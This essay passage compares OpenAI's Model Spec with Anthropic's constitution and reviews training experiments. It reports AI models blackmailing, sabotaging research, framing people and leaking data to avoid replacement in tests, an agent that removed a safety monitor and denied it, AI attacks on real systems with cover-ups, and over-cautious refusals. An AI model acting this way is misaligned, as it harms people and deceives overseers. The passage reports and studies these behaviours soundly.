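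A writer can fix each of these faults by adding another exception, but the number of exceptions in R1 kept growing for years. The alternative is to explain what the rules are for and let the model work out the exceptions.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had a section of default guidance on formatting and delivery, including bullet points and code snippets. The version of 29 October 2026 removes much of the detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. It organises its remaining guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations that their instructions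 don't explicitly address.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions line by line and found them similar in both philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions are the same, and the order of authority is essentially the same. Mowshowitz argues that the five values are still rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue, and that the gap between the Model Spec and the constitution has, if anything, widened. He also objects to OpenAI removing instructions to love humanity and be curious as if these were matters of style.

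His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the examples have the same weakness as demonstrations by a driver who never leaves the middle of the lane.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether including reasons in a specification helps, using two open Qwen models. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. They trained the models on documents about one of the specifications, then on example conversations that followed it. Afterwards, each model acted as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data.

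Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour. The clearest difference was in how often a model twisted its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In the older Qwen model, this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In the newer one, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The version with reasons still contained all five rules, so the experiment is better evidence for explaining rules than for replacing them with reasons.

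### What carries over to new situations

Kutasov and colleagues studied a similar problem in Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional tests, the model sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when this would serve its goals. The researchers first trained it using only examples of the AI behaving well in situations much like the tests. They then tried examples in which it also reasoned about its ethics. Finally, they used conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

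| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests, even though the model never faced a dilemma of its own during this training. The model trained on advice also generalised better, doing best overall on a separate and much broader set of checks for misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

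Giving advice isn't enough by itself. Without the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered at least as much as the type of situation. This result is also the best evidence here that the text of a specification helps in training.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further tests, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested a limited set of situations, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

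Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also wrote that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed.

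The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training data generalizes much better than other data, but they tested older models, mostly in invented situations. Their results don't establish that even the better data generalizes well enough for agents with access to real systems. On current evidence, reasons and principles are a better basis for training than examples alone, but developers can't yet rely on either to cover situations they didn't foresee.

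### The case for firm rules

A firm rule is easier to check than a value. Anyone can check code for syntax errors by running it, but a judge deciding whether a model acted "with care" needs a view of what care requires. Xie and colleagues could search for contradictions only because they could pair most statements with a condition and an outcome. A specification consisting only of values would contain few outright contradictions, but mainly because it would give so little guidance on any particular case.

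Rules also make behaviour more predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework and says people should be able to understand and help shape AI. If people can tell what a rule requires, they can object to it before it affects them. This is harder when the outcome depends on a model's judgement.

Judgement can also fail in ways that a rule would prevent. An agent that decides it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to a real system. The October Spec therefore tells OpenAI's models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would replace that person's judgement with its own.

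Rules work best when a mistake would be serious or irreversible and the author can describe the forbidden action clearly. They work less well when the right action depends on details nobody can list in advance. Both companies use a mixture, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a firm rule is harder to distort when the model has also learned the reason for it.

### Whether the text or the training is at fault

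When a deployed model behaves badly, outsiders often can't tell whether its specification or its training is to blame. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Xie and colleagues add that nobody outside the company knows which version of the Spec a particular model was trained on. If two OpenAI models disagree, the cause may be ambiguity in the Spec, different training, or a difference in capability.

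Agreement among models doesn't prove that a specification is sound either, because they may all resolve a contradiction in the same way. In the stress test, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see this as a conflict within the Spec, which asked for factual accuracy but also said that no topic was off limits. But the Spec contained a similar example about a tobacco company, in which the model should help without moral comment. So the text may have been clear enough, and training may have made the models too cautious.

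According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. No reasonable reading of an instruction to be honest allows this, so better wording would probably not have prevented the denial.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a specification by changing it and keeping the rest of the training fixed. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained an AI's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations in which the AI expressed these preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The specification must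 have caused this difference, because the rest of the training was the same.

Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude 4's blackmail mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tool use. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the same harmful requests, the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster, even though it never needed the tools.

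Outside researchers can run such experiments on open models, as Li and colleagues did. For the models that most people use, only the developers can change the training and see the effect.
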